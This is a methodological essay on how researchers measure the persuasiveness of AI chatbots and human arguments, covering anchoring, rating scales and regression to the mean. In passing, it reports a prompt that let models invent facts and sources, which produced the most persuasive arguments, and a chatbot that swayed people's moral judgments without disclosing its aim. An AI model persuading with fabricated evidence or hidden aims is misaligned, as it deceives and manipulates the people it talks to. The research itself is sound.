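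Another remedy is to ask some questions in other units or in words. Haaland and colleagues regard worded answers as immune to numerical anchoring, but people disagree about what counts as a "very low" risk. It is also often unclear which way a worded answer should move. For example, someone who learns that 12% of the American population are immigrants might have expected more or fewer, and researchers can't tell which unless they asked for a numerical estimate beforehand. A good compromise may be to ask for a ranking, such as whether AI or nuclear war is more likely to cause human extinction. The experiment by Lergetporer and colleagues suggests that anchors have little effect on such answers.

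Questions about related beliefs are useful because learning one thing tends to change what people believe about others. In one experiment that Haaland and colleagues describe, information about inflation also changed what people expected of economic growth. A participant who has really concluded that AI is less dangerous should also see less need for laws to control it. However, the related question needs different units, because the recession anchors also changed answers to other questions answered in percent.

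It is poor evidence against anchoring if people who started further from the stated number moved more, though researchers often check for this too and many take it as a sign of real learning. Under the rule in the example of the three people, the person at 40% moves furthest whether they learned something from the experts or merely anchored on the number.

Varying the source of a number can help distinguish learning from anchoring. Haaland and colleagues cite an experiment in which people changed their beliefs about ethnic discrimination more when the information came from experts than when it came from ordinary people. Learning should depend on the source in this way, whereas a pure anchor should work about equally well whoever supplied it.

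A second survey some weeks later gives the anchor time to wear off. Economists usually wait between one and eight weeks. Haaland and colleagues call anchoring short-lived, but a week may not be long enough. In experiments by Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, between a quarter and two fifths of the effect remained after an average of nearly nine days, and an older study by Mussweiler found no clear decline after one week. People also forget what they learn, so an effect that fades was not necessarily anchoring. An effect that lasts two months is much harder to explain as anchoring.

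### Numbers in AI persuasion experiments

How much anchoring matters for AI persuasion depends on what researchers ask. In the large British experiments, participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100. A chatbot that argues about household bills will mention many numbers, but most will be in pounds, and numbers that measure something other than the answer have little anchoring effect. A claim that 80% of doctors support the policy is more of a risk because it is closer to the answer scale. The risk is greatest in experiments that ask for a probability, because arguments about a probability often state one.

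*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that could help answer this question. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and then received advice on five of them. Some discussed the question with a language model that argued for one of the answers, while others saw only a line giving the answer the AI assistant considered correct. The conversations were substantially more persuasive than the line alone, so the argument had an effect beyond that of stating an answer.

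The experiment doesn't isolate anchoring, because a question with only two possible answers has no number that could pull people partway toward it. The same comparison would work for a question about probability. One group would talk to a chatbot that gives its reasons and the experts' figure, a second would get the same reasons without the figure, and a third would see only the figure. If the figure alone moved people as far as the full conversation, the chatbot's reasons would have added nothing measurable. Real forecasts often disagree, so researchers could also vary the figure without deceiving anyone. Economists have done this by telling some people about a forecaster who put the chance of a recession at 5% and others about one who put it at 35%.

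## What do people report when they rate an argument as convincing?

Researchers can avoid most numeric anchors by asking about the argument instead of the issue. Readers can't use a figure of 5% in a text to decide where to mark a scale from "not at all convincing" to "very convincing". Such ratings of perceived persuasiveness are also easier to collect, because researchers don't need to measure baseline beliefs or include a control group. But people can interpret the question in several ways, and researchers can't tell from a rating which interpretation someone used.

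### One argument, five scores

Suppose a chatbot has to argue that a city should build a tram line to its hospital. It writes: "Mrs Adler is eighty-one. Twice this winter she stood in the rain for a bus that never came, and missed her doctor. Nobody should miss a doctor because of a bus." Ruth, a participant who works in transport planning, must rate how convincing this was from 1 to 5.

| What Ruth takes the question to mean | Score | Her reason |
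|---|---|---|
| Is it well written? | 5 | It is short, and she can picture the bus stop. |
| Do I agree with it? | 4 | Nobody should miss a doctor because of a bus, but she doubts that many buses never come. |
| Would it move other people? | 3 | It might work on people with elderly parents, and on few others. |
| Does it support the claim? | 2 | More buses would solve the problem for far less money. |
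| Did it move me? | 1 | She thinks exactly what she thought before about the tram. |

If five people shared all of Ruth's opinions but each interpreted the question differently, their average rating would be 3. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the argument was middling and that people disagreed about it. Only the last row is about a persuasion effect, and the third row is a forecast of one.

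Which text gets the higher rating can also depend on the reading, as perhaps happened with the control text about music in the AI Impacts poll. Good prose can raise a rating too. Hoeken, Fikkers and colleagues (2022), in *The Perceived Convincingness Model*, discuss how ease of reading and emotion affect judgments of convincingness, and argue that trusting such feelings is rational under some conditions. Those conditions may hold less often for AI-written text, since a language model can write a bad argument as smoothly as a good one.

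Established questionnaires also mix the readings. *Can I Influence You?* lists the items earlier researchers used to measure persuasiveness. Some cover whether a system would "influence me", others whether its messages are "logical" or its content "accurate", and one covers whether people enjoy using it. *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance*, a trial of messages about exercise, adds up three answers, each scored from 0 to 3: whether the material was convincing, whether it would make inactive people of the reader's age more active, and whether it would help to convince friends and family. Someone who found the material definitely convincing but expected it to have no effect on anyone gets 3 points, the same as someone who answered a lukewarm "no" to all three questions.

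Asking several questions would do little harm if the answers always agreed. Dillard and Ye (2008), in *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages*, tested whether they do with 155 students and 100 members of the community. They found two kinds of judgment, one about the message's overall impact and one about its particular qualities, though a single more general judgment might lie behind both. People who admire a message's qualities therefore tend to expect it to have an impact. But a researcher who wants to know whether AI-written text is merely well written needs cases where the two judgments differ.

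### Do better-rated messages work better?

The usual evidence that ratings are useful is their correlation with attitudes. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude towards what it recommended. The figure is corrected for random measurement error, which would otherwise make the correlation look weaker. They concluded that ratings are valuable for testing messages before a campaign.

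A correlation of 0.41 across people may be a poor guide to which of two messages to use. In the invented example below, four people read message A and four others read message B. Each person rates the message they read from 1 to 5, and we assume we know how many points it moved them.

| | Ratings | Points moved |
|---|---|---|
| Message A | 3, 4, 4, 5 (average 4) | 0, 2, 4, 6 (average 3) |
| Message B | 2, 3, 3, 4 (average 3) | 2, 4, 6, 8 (average 5) |

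Across the eight people, ratings and movement correlate at 0.47, slightly more strongly than in the meta-analysis. Within each group, the people who gave higher ratings moved at least as far as the others. But message A has higher ratings even though message B works better, so choosing by ratings would mean picking the less effective message. A positive correlation across people therefore doesn't establish how the messages rank.

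Ratings of a message can predict behaviour even when the message has no effect. Someone who already plans to eat less meat sees an advertisement against meat, finds it convincing and eats less meat the following month. A devoted meat eater finds the same advertisement silly and keeps eating as much meat as before. Their ratings predict their behaviour, although the advertisement influenced neither of them. Several studies fit this pattern. Non-smokers, for instance, tend to rate anti-smoking messages as more effective than smokers do.

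In *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, Dillard, Shen and Vail (2007) compared how well different causal models fitted people's answers about messages that appeal to fear. The data favoured models in which perceived effectiveness leads to actual effectiveness. But two of the four data sets recorded everything at one time, so it is hard to rule out that people's earlier sympathy for the advice produced both their ratings of the message and their apparent persuasion.

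To test whether ratings can identify the more persuasive of two messages, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe collected 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both ratings and effects. In *Message Pretesting Using Assessments of Expected or Perceived Persuasiveness* (2018), he reported that the message with the better rating was also the more effective one in 58% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

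The ratings were right for 87 or 88 of the 151 pairs, which is not significantly different from the 75 or so expected from a coin toss. If the pairs were independent, chance alone would produce a result that far from half roughly once in every 14 to 20 attempts. The true success rate could plausibly be between about 50% and 66%, so ratings may be slightly useful, but they are not a dependable way to pick the more persuasive message. O'Keefe also calculated a rank correlation between messages' ratings and their effects in each of 35 studies, and the average was −0.05, practically zero.

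The 58% figure somewhat understates the accuracy of ratings, because the measured winner isn't always the better message. If two messages truly differ by half the standard error of the comparison, the better one comes out ahead about 69% of the time, so even perfect ratings would score about 69%. If they differ by a quarter of the standard error, the limit is 60%. Many pairs of messages on the same subject probably differ very little, which would help explain the low score but isn't a reason to rely on ratings.

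People do no better when researchers ask them directly to predict which messages will persuade others. Kalla, Broockman and colleagues measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and more than 21,000 members of the public which messages had worked best. Both groups did barely better than chance, according to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*. The practitioners persuade people for a living, so vague wording and careless participants can't fully explain the poor predictions.

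### The case for ratings

In a reply to O'Keefe that same year, Joseph Cappella, another communication researcher, argued that ratings are a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. The efficiency claim is easy to accept. Suppose two messages differ by half a standard deviation in their ratings and by a twentieth of one in their effects on attitudes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher needs about 60 readers per message for ratings and about 6,000 for attitudes. Someone with thirty drafts and a small budget can't run thirty experiments of that size, so they need another way to choose a draft.

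Validity is harder to establish, but newer evidence is more favourable than O'Keefe's. In *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial of anti-vaping advertisements. Participants who rated the advertisements as more effective at the start were less susceptible to vaping much later. Questions about the effect on the participant predicted this better than questions about message quality, as one would expect if Ruth's first and last rows measure different things.

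The trial covers one topic, so it can't replace a success rate across 151 pairs. But it suggests that ratings are most likely to help when the raters are the message's intended audience, when they report its effect on themselves, and when the messages differ a good deal. Ratings are least likely to help with two polished texts for the same claim, which is the usual comparison between language models.

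Experiments still depend on how this dispute is resolved. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) measured the success of tailored political advertisements by asking people to rate them on a five-point agreement scale. The paper acknowledges the critics' point about people and messages, and cites the trial by Ma and colleagues in reply. Its result holds as a finding about which advertisements people *think* are persuasive, but it doesn't establish whether the tailored ones would also change more opinions.

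### Ratings in the evidence on AI

Hölbling and colleagues found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders, with AI ahead by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Eight of the twelve estimates behind this average measured attitudes to an issue or agreement with a claim, one measured what people intended to do, and one measured whether they went along with the persuader. The other two were ratings of vaccination messages, some of them written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The researchers classified these ratings as attitudes and didn't test whether results differed by type of outcome.

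Their published model allows a rough test. It predicts AI's advantage from the AI system, the subject and whether participants read a fixed text or had a conversation. Its coefficients add up to a predicted AI advantage of 0.17 standard deviations in the two ratings of the message. For the other three studies of fixed texts, which measured attitudes and intentions, they add up to a human advantage of 0.05 to 0.10.

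If all twelve estimates counted equally, removing the ratings would lower the overall average only from 0.02 to about zero. The ratings could affect comparisons between systems more. With subject and format held constant, the same statistical model estimates that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are more persuasive than the newer GPT-4, by 0.22 standard deviations. But none of the seven studies tested both generations, and only one pair of studies allows a comparison on the same subject in the same format. One had people rate vaccination messages by GPT-3, while the other measured policy support and intentions after people read health stories by GPT-4. The older systems may therefore seem more persuasive because people were asked an easier question. The difference could also be due to chance, since the model has six coefficients for seven studies, and Hölbling and colleagues warn of overfitting.

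Some comparisons between AI and human arguments rely only on people's judgments about what would persuade someone else. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, took 100 replies that had earned a delta and had GPT-3.5, by then an old model, write an alternative to each. Three crowdworkers judged which reply in each pair was more likely to change the poster's view, and the majority chose the AI reply in 83% of cases.

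All the human replies had already changed the poster's mind, whereas no poster ever saw the AI replies. The AI might have persuaded even more posters, but the 83% doesn't measure that. It may partly reflect which reply the crowdworkers themselves agreed with. Dönmez and Falenska also asked them about agreement, and the counts imply that the majority agreed with only the AI reply in 34 cases and with only the human reply in 8. They chose the AI reply in 31 of the 34 and the human reply in 6 of the 8. Eight cases are very few, but the preference for AI seems to have reversed when people agreed only with the human. Agreement doesn't fully explain the preference, because they still chose the AI reply in 50 of the 58 cases where they agreed with both.

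OpenAI used the same forum in an evaluation described in its 2024 report on the model o1. People graded the persuasiveness of unlabelled replies, some by AI models and some by forum users. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply would get a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one. A model at the 80th percentile had therefore written replies that graders usually rated as more persuasive than the human ones. This does not mean that it changed 80% of minds, or that it could change more minds than 80% of the forum's users. The evaluation is no longer used, but people still quote such percentiles as if they were persuasion effects.

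### AI models as judges

Having a language model judge the arguments would be cheaper still. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tried this in 2024 alongside an experiment with people. The human participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words and rated their support again. In the automated version, models carried out the whole procedure, including the shifts in view. Their scores did not correlate well with the human results.

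Anthropic suggested three reasons. Models may rate their own arguments higher, which would distort a comparison between AI and human writers. They may be sycophantic and agree too readily with any argument, which would make every argument look strong. Or they may lack the social understanding that the task requires.

A fourth possible reason is that only three people read each argument, which makes the human data noisy. Suppose individual shifts have a standard deviation of 1 point, while the arguments' true average effects have a standard deviation of a quarter of a point. Most of the variation in three-reader averages would then be random error, and even a judge that scored every argument's true effect exactly would correlate with those averages at only about 0.4. With 100 readers per argument, the correlation would be about 0.93. A poor match with the human results therefore doesn't prove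 that the judge is poor. The models of early 2024 were also much weaker than today's.

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, studied judgments of convincingness instead of changes of opinion. They started with 250 pairs of arguments in English and German, had GPT-4o make emotional arguments calmer and calm ones more emotional while keeping their content, and asked people which argument in each pair was more convincing. In more than half of cases, the change of tone didn't affect people's choice. When it did, emotion helped more often than it hurt. Eleven language models showed broadly the same pattern but poorly matched the finer effects of emotion on individual judgments.

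This kind of judge may be good enough to compare two systems over thousands of arguments, since many of its errors could cancel, but it would be worse for picking the best of ten drafts. Even a model that agreed perfectly with people would have the problem O'Keefe found, because its ratings would be as weakly linked to actual effects as human ratings are. Testing whether a model can predict persuasion requires comparing its predictions with measured changes of opinion for each message, with enough readers per message.

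### Better questions

Naming the claim and the person in the question removes much of the ambiguity. Researchers could replace "How convincing was this?" with "How strong a reason does this text give for building the tram line?" or "How much did this text change your own view of the tram line?" Ruth would answer 2 to the first and 1 to the second, and a researcher would know why. Both questions are legitimate. *On the Conceptual Ambiguity Surrounding Perceived Message Effectiveness* points out that most research concerns effects on the respondent, but some has to ask about effects on someone else, such as whether a message would help a close relative keep to a treatment.

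A scale from the University of North Carolina has more specific items. *Tailored Cigarette Warning Messages* lists its three statements, including "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke". They name the behaviour and the person, but participants still have to rate how strongly they agree, and agreeing with any of the three counts as rating the message effective. This leaves the scale open to acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with survey statements regardless of their content.

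Yes-saying, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, largely cancels out when researchers compare randomly formed groups. But it raises the ratings themselves, so an average above the midpoint doesn't show that people found the message convincing. It can also create a correlation between ratings and attitudes when both use agreement scales, because the same people agree with "the message was convincing" and "I support the policy". If the habit explained a fifth of the variation in each answer and nothing else linked them, the answers would correlate at 0.2, nearly half the correlation that Dillard, Weber and Vail reported.

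Reversing some statements helps, as it did with the policy items in the large British experiments. Usually it is simpler to replace the statement with a question, such as "How much, if at all, did this message put you off smoking?", with answers from "not at all" to "a great deal". People then have no statement to agree with, though they can still be wrong about what changed their minds.

Asking people for their views on the issue before and after the message, with a control group, avoids that problem because nobody has to explain their own change. It also seems useful for ranking messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message, and found that the messages' relative effectiveness was strikingly similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The British petition experiments, however, found no such match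 between attitudes and signatures.

When researchers need people to judge the arguments themselves, paired choices tend to be more reliable than separate ratings, as Chen and Eger note. Two people may disagree about what deserves a 4 and still agree on which of two texts is stronger. Chen and Eger paired each version of an argument with a different argument for the same position, rather than with its own rewrite, so that people would be less inclined to answer from a general opinion about whether emotion *ought* to convince. However, a paired choice gives only a ranking, and the winner may be the better of two arguments that changed nobody's mind. Paired choices also need the same careful wording, because the crowdworkers who read the ChangeMyView replies were making a paired choice too.

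Researchers can find out how people interpret the question by interviewing about a dozen pilot participants before the main study. Each participant answers the question, restates it in their own words and explains their rating. Someone who gave a 2 because more buses would be cheaper was judging whether the text supports the claim. If another participant gave a 5 because the text was nicely written, the question needs rewriting.

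## How far would answers move with no argument at all?

When researchers ask people for their views before and after an argument, many would give a different second answer even if they had read nothing in between. In some designs these differences cancel out, but in others they add up to a steady drift that looks just like persuasion.

### Why extreme answers fall back

Over a century ago, Francis Galton described regression to the mean after finding that, on average, tall parents have children shorter than themselves and short parents have children taller than themselves. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recounts this history and warns that, without an equivalent comparison group, it is easy to mistake regression for a programme's effect.

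In survey answers, the cause is random error. Suppose first answers on a 0–100 scale have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, so their variance is 25² = 625. If 500 of this comes from stable differences between people and 125 from random error, the reliability of the answers is 500 ÷ 625 = 0.8.

Now consider everyone who answered 80. Some have a stable view of 70 and erred upwards by 10 points, while others have a stable view of 90 and erred downwards by 10. Both errors are equally common, but more people have a stable view of 70, because 70 is closer to the average. So among people who answered 80, upward errors outnumber downward ones. If answers follow a normal distribution, a fifth of the group's distance from the average is error, the same share as in the variance. That is 6 of the 30 points. The next time they answer, their errors average zero, and their expected answer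 is 74. In general:

expected second answer = average + reliability × (first answer − average)

Nobody is expected to move if the reliability is 1, while at 0 everyone's expected second answer is the average, whatever they said first. The formula describes groups, so a person who first answered 80 may still give a higher second answer.

### Two ways to build in a drift

Suppose a chatbot always argues against the participant's view and persuades nobody.

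| First answer | The chatbot argues for | Expected second answer | Apparent persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | a lower number | 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74 | 6 points |
| 20 | a higher number | 50 + 0.8 × (−30) = 26 | 6 points |

A researcher who counts movement towards the chatbot's side would report a persuasion effect of 6 points. (If the chatbot took a random side, as many people would drift away from its position as towards it.)

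*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used a chatbot of this kind. GPT-4 argued against participants' starting positions on immigration in one experiment and on politics in the classroom in another, with about 1,800 Americans in each. The control group read or chatted about board games. Most of the persuasive messages moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points relative to this group, so a drift of 6 points would have been larger than the effect. The control group deals with this problem, especially where the paper compares people who started on the same side, because regression then moves both groups in the same direction.

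Researchers can also create a drift by choosing whom to admit. Suppose they want to reduce a belief and admit only people who answer above 50. If answers are normally distributed, ignoring the ends of the scale, the upper half averages 0.8 standard deviations (here 20 points) above the middle. Those admitted therefore start at about 70, and the formula puts their second answers at 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 66, so their belief seems to have fallen by 4 points. If the researchers admit only people above 75, the average falls from about 88 to 80.5. The drift is larger when researchers select more committed believers.

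### The average of an unselected group

Regression to the mean can't move a group's average if the group wasn't selected by its first answers. If the first answers average 50, the formula gives 50 + 0.8 × (50 − 50) = 50. People above the average drift down and people below it drift up, so the movements cancel.

Kestin and Soares's Harvard survey is a good test case because it had no control group. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the average estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Kestin and Soares didn't select people based on their first answers, so regression to the mean is a poor explanation for the rise.

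This audience's first answers were high compared with those of AI researchers, who gave an average of only 16.2% on a similar question in a 2023 survey. People who come to a lecture on AI risk may be more worried than most, and a stable difference like that would not shrink through regression to the mean. If a passing scare had brought some of them to the hall, regression would have lowered their later answers, which would make the rise even harder to explain. First answers also did not significantly predict who moved, though with only seven wide ranges to choose from, many small errors would not show up.

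The arguments may have persuaded people, or social pressure may have led them to report more concern. Spending an hour on the subject could also have given them second thoughts that no speaker intended, or changed what they took "likely" to mean when they chose a range.

Dropout may also have inflated the average rise. Forty people completed only the first survey, some perhaps because the talk did not impress them. If all forty had kept their first answers, the average rise would shrink from 6.4 points to 4.4. For the average rise to be zero, they would have had to lower their answers by an average of 14 points, which seems unlikely.

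Random error can't explain the pattern among the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject beforehand. Nine raised their answer and nobody lowered it. If rises and falls were equally likely, all nine changes would be rises once in 512 times. The average rise was 12 points in this group, 10 among people with moderate knowledge and 3 among those who knew a great deal. The answers of the ten self-described experts fell by 4 points on average, but only two of them changed their answer.

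We would expect this if people learned from arguments they hadn't heard before. But newcomers may also have weaker opinions, which social pressure can move more easily. And Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might well have felt they had known very little.

Asking a second audience the same questions before and after a lecture on black holes would have shown how much people's answers change just from answering twice, but not how much of the rise came from social pressure, because nobody at that lecture would have been arguing that AI is dangerous.

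### Conspiracy beliefs with and without an argument

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they found credible and explain why. A language model summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered 50 or more, which made regression to the mean a real risk.

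In the second of two experiments, 336 people discussed their theory with GPT-5.2, which argued against it. A control group of 203 talked with an AI about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system. Belief fell by 14.6 points in the first group, from 80.5 to 65.9, and by 1.4 points in the control group. After adjusting for first answers, the difference was 13.1 points. Among people who started above 50, 23% of the first group ended below 50, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Regression to the mean therefore explains very little of this effect.

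The controls' drift was smaller than the 4 points in the invented example, probably because the threshold excluded few people. Participants had said in their own words that they believed the theory, and only about one in nine then gave a rating below 50. If those low ratings averaged 25, the average before the cut would have been about 75. With a reliability of 0.8, the formula predicts a fall of about 1.2 points. Participants also gave both ratings in the same session, so many could remember the first one.

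The first experiment had no such control group. Belief fell by 10.9 points after the standard dialogue and by 3.8 points when the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning. If answers also drifted by 1.4 points, that would account for about an eighth of the first fall and more than a third of the second. Comparing the two versions is safer because Costello and colleagues assigned people to them at random, so any drift should have been about the same in both.

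Writing about their reasons might also have briefly made participants more confident, so their ratings would soon have dropped anyway. To test this, Costello and colleagues had some people in the first experiment rate the theory before describing their evidence. This group's ratings started at 82.5 and fell by 10.3 points, which is very close to the standard result.

### Five minutes and two weeks

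The drift also depends on the time between the two answers. Someone who accidentally gives an 8 can remember it five minutes later and repeat it, and will probably still be in the same mood. The error then carries over to the second answer, so there is little regression. After two weeks, the person has usually forgotten the answer and the mood has passed, so there is more regression. The reliability in the formula should therefore be the correlation between first and second answers among people who received no argument, measured over the same interval as in the experiment.

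Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, measured both intervals. They recruited 54 people at the University of Hong Kong and excluded one for incomplete data. The remaining 53 rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, including a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. After four of the ratings, participants spent five minutes discussing the act with a chatbot. Without disclosing its aim, the chatbot argued for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. After the other four ratings, they chatted about a neutral topic. They rated every act again immediately afterwards and about two weeks later.

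The average rating in the control condition was 5.40 at first, 5.40 after the chat and 5.37 two weeks later. Individual ratings could still have drifted, because regression to the mean lowers high ratings and raises low ones, which can leave the average flat.

The main comparison has a related weakness. For acts that people discussed with the chatbot, Teng and colleagues counted any movement towards the chatbot's goal as positive. For the control acts, they counted rises as positive and falls as negative. Regression to the mean would raise the first score and largely cancel out in the second, so a gap between the scores could appear even if the chatbot persuaded no one.

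A further analysis in their supplement is more convincing. It separates control ratings that started above 5 from those that started below. Five minutes later, neither set had changed significantly, whereas ratings of the acts that people had discussed with the chatbot had moved in the direction it argued for. This is good evidence of immediate persuasion. After two weeks, however, the high control ratings had fallen significantly, and the low ones had risen slightly but not significantly. Teng and colleagues attribute the fall to regression to the mean.

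This makes the claim about lasting effects harder to assess. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately afterwards and was 6.81 after two weeks. Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted and even grew. But the high control ratings fell during those two weeks while the others stayed about level, narrowing the gap. The persuasion may have faded while regression lowered the ratings, which together would keep the average roughly flat.

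First ratings averaged about 6 across all the acts. If a single rating had a reliability of 0.7 over two weeks, regression to the mean alone would lower 7.48 to about 7.04, which is about two thirds of the total fall. Some of the persuasion may well have lasted. To find out how much, researchers would need to compare the change from the first rating to the last with the same change in the high control ratings.

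### Anthropic's control for drift

In April 2024, Anthropic published an early attempt to measure, with human readers, how persuasive successive language models were. The models are long out of date, but the study is still a useful example because its control group didn't test what readers might assume it did.

The company chose 28 topics on which it thought few people had firm opinions, such as the moderation of online content and ethical rules for exploring space. It wrote two opposing claims on each topic, 56 in all. Three people wrote an argument for each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Five Claude models wrote arguments for the same claims under four prompts. One prompt asked for logical reasoning, another for the rhetoric of an expert writer, and a third for a case that would win over sceptics. The fourth allowed the model to invent facts and sources.

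In total, 3,832 people took part. Anthropic measured persuasiveness as the average change in readers' support for a claim, on the scale from 1 to 7, after they read one argument for it. Most people's support either stayed the same or rose by one point. The human arguments scored highest, but the difference from those by Claude 3 Opus, the newest large model, was not statistically significant. Among both the small and the large models, each generation scored higher than the one before. The prompt that allowed invented facts produced the most persuasive arguments overall.

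Anthropic also wanted to know how much answers would change because of inattention, response habits or random noise. As a control, it had people read arguments by Claude 2 against indisputable facts, such as that water freezes at 0°C at normal pressure. Their answers hardly changed on average, and Anthropic concluded that the control had worked as expected.

This result rules out the possibility that many participants clicked at random or followed any argument they read, since either would have lowered agreement that water freezes at 0°C. But it can't show how far answers drift on contested claims. People who know the freezing point of water will answer 7 both times because they have no doubts to reconsider. Asked whether the law should regulate emotional AI companions, the same people might hesitate between 4 and 5, and think harder about it the second time. They can also raise their answer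 to please the researchers without denying something they know to be true, and Anthropic lists such pressure among the study's limitations.

Regression to the mean should not have moved the overall average, since Anthropic describes no selection by first answers, but second thoughts and the wish to please could have. Suppose one model scores 0.5 and another 0.4, and 0.3 of each score is drift. The first model still ranks higher, but the true effects are 0.2 and 0.1, so it is twice as persuasive rather than a quarter more persuasive. Anthropic's main findings are comparisons between writers, which hold up if participants were assigned to arguments at random, but the size of the effects is much less certain.

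A better control group would have rated the same contested claims before and after reading something unrelated. This would have measured how much people's ratings change when they reconsider, though not how much they change to please a researcher who has just shown them an argument.

### Unreliable questions and apparent backfire

Drift can also make an argument seem counterproductive. In the AI Impacts poll, 15% of people in the main round lowered their estimate of the danger after reading a text, usually one arguing that the danger was real. Such falls are easy to interpret as a backfire effect, in which an argument or correction strengthens the belief it was meant to weaken.

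*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation in two experiments with 388 and 532 Americans. Participants rated how far they believed 21 false claims on a scale from 0 to 10, and again three weeks later. One group read a correction after rating each claim, and the control group did not. The researchers counted a rise of two points or more as an increase in belief.

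In the first experiment, an average of 13% of corrected participants believed a claim more strongly three weeks later, compared with 24% of the control group. The second experiment showed a similar difference. No claim had a significantly higher rate of increase among corrected participants than among controls. Without a control group, the corrections might have seemed to backfire for that 13%.

The apparent backfire rate varied greatly between claims and tended to be higher for claims with less reliable ratings. Swire-Thompson and colleagues estimated each claim's reliability by correlating the control group's first ratings with its ratings three weeks later. The correlation between reliability and apparent backfire rate was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. Unfamiliar claims tended to be the least reliable. One was that Marmite, a British yeast spread, consists mainly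 of meat. Few Americans will have a settled view about that, so the same person may give it a 2 one month and a 5 the next. Estimates of the probability of human extinction could be just as unstable.

A simple remedy is to average several questions about the same belief, because their errors partly cancel. If one question has reliability *r*, and the errors in *k* equally good questions are independent, the reliability of their average is

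*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Three questions with a reliability of 0.6 each have a combined reliability of about 0.82, which reduces the expected drift of someone who starts 30 points above the average from 12 points to about 5.5. Argyle and colleagues averaged three questions, as did the large British experiments. In an earlier review, Swire-Thompson and two colleagues found that single-question measures made up half of those they examined but accounted for 81% of reported backfire effects. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes a later experiment that repeated a study with an apparent backfire effect, using several questions for each outcome, and did not find the effect.

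But more reliable questions don't prevent every kind of drift. In both experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, the control group's average belief in the false claims rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation over the three weeks. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because nobody had selected the participants by their first answers. The researchers attribute it to the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a statement more believable when it is familiar. Just asking people about a claim can therefore make them believe it a little more, without any argument.

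### Subtracting the first answer or adjusting for it

Researchers with a control group can compare change scores (the second answer minus the first) or adjust the final difference for the first answers. Both methods gave similar results in the example about closing a city centre to cars. A change score treats a person's first answer as the best guess of what they would say next without the message, while adjustment allows for some regression to the mean.

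Suppose the population average is 50, the reliability is 0.8, and the message has no effect. By chance, the message group starts at 52 and the control group at 48. Regression to the mean then moves them to 51.6 and 48.4. Change scores give a persuasion effect of −0.8 points, because the message group fell by 0.4 and the control group rose by 0.4. Adjusting for starting scores gives an effect of zero, because the expected remaining gap is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points, the same as the observed gap.

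Across many randomized experiments, the errors in change scores average out. Bouka, Pagkalidou and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes* that analyzing change scores and adjusting for first answers are both generally valid in randomized trials, though adjustment may be more efficient. The gain depends on how closely first and second answers correlate. The table shows how many people each group needs to match the precision of 1,000 people who answer only afterwards, if answers vary equally before and after.

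| Correlation between answers | With change scores | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,400 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 750 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 360 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 190 |

If people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8 or 0.9, the choice between change scores and adjustment hardly matters. But if the correlation is below 0.5, change scores are less precise than ignoring the first answers, because subtracting a noisy answer adds its error to the result. Adjustment never has this problem in a large sample, so it is the better default for an experiment.

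Without random assignment, either method can mislead. Suppose people who choose to talk to a chatbot average 70, those who don't average 50, and nobody changes their view. If both averages reflect stable opinions, neither group moves and change scores correctly give zero. Adjustment predicts that the first group will fall to 66, so when it stays at 70, the method gives a false persuasion effect of 4 points. Now suppose instead that a researcher gave the chatbot to people because their first answers were high, and compared them with a cross-section of the same population. The chatbot group's average would fall to 66 even if nobody changed their view. Adjustment would then correctly give zero, but change scores would make it look as if the chatbot had lowered answers by 4 points.

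Researchers can't tell from the numbers alone which situation they are in, which helps explain why statisticians still argue about whether to adjust for first measurements. Bouka and colleagues examined 102 observational health studies and found that 49% adjusted for them, 44% did not and 7% reported both analyses. Few justified the decision.

Neither method can replace a control group, since both work by comparing groups. A researcher who has only treated participants can use the formula to estimate how far regression to the mean would have moved their answers, if someone has measured the question's reliability over a similar interval. But that estimate leaves out the effects of second thoughts, familiarity and the wish to please.

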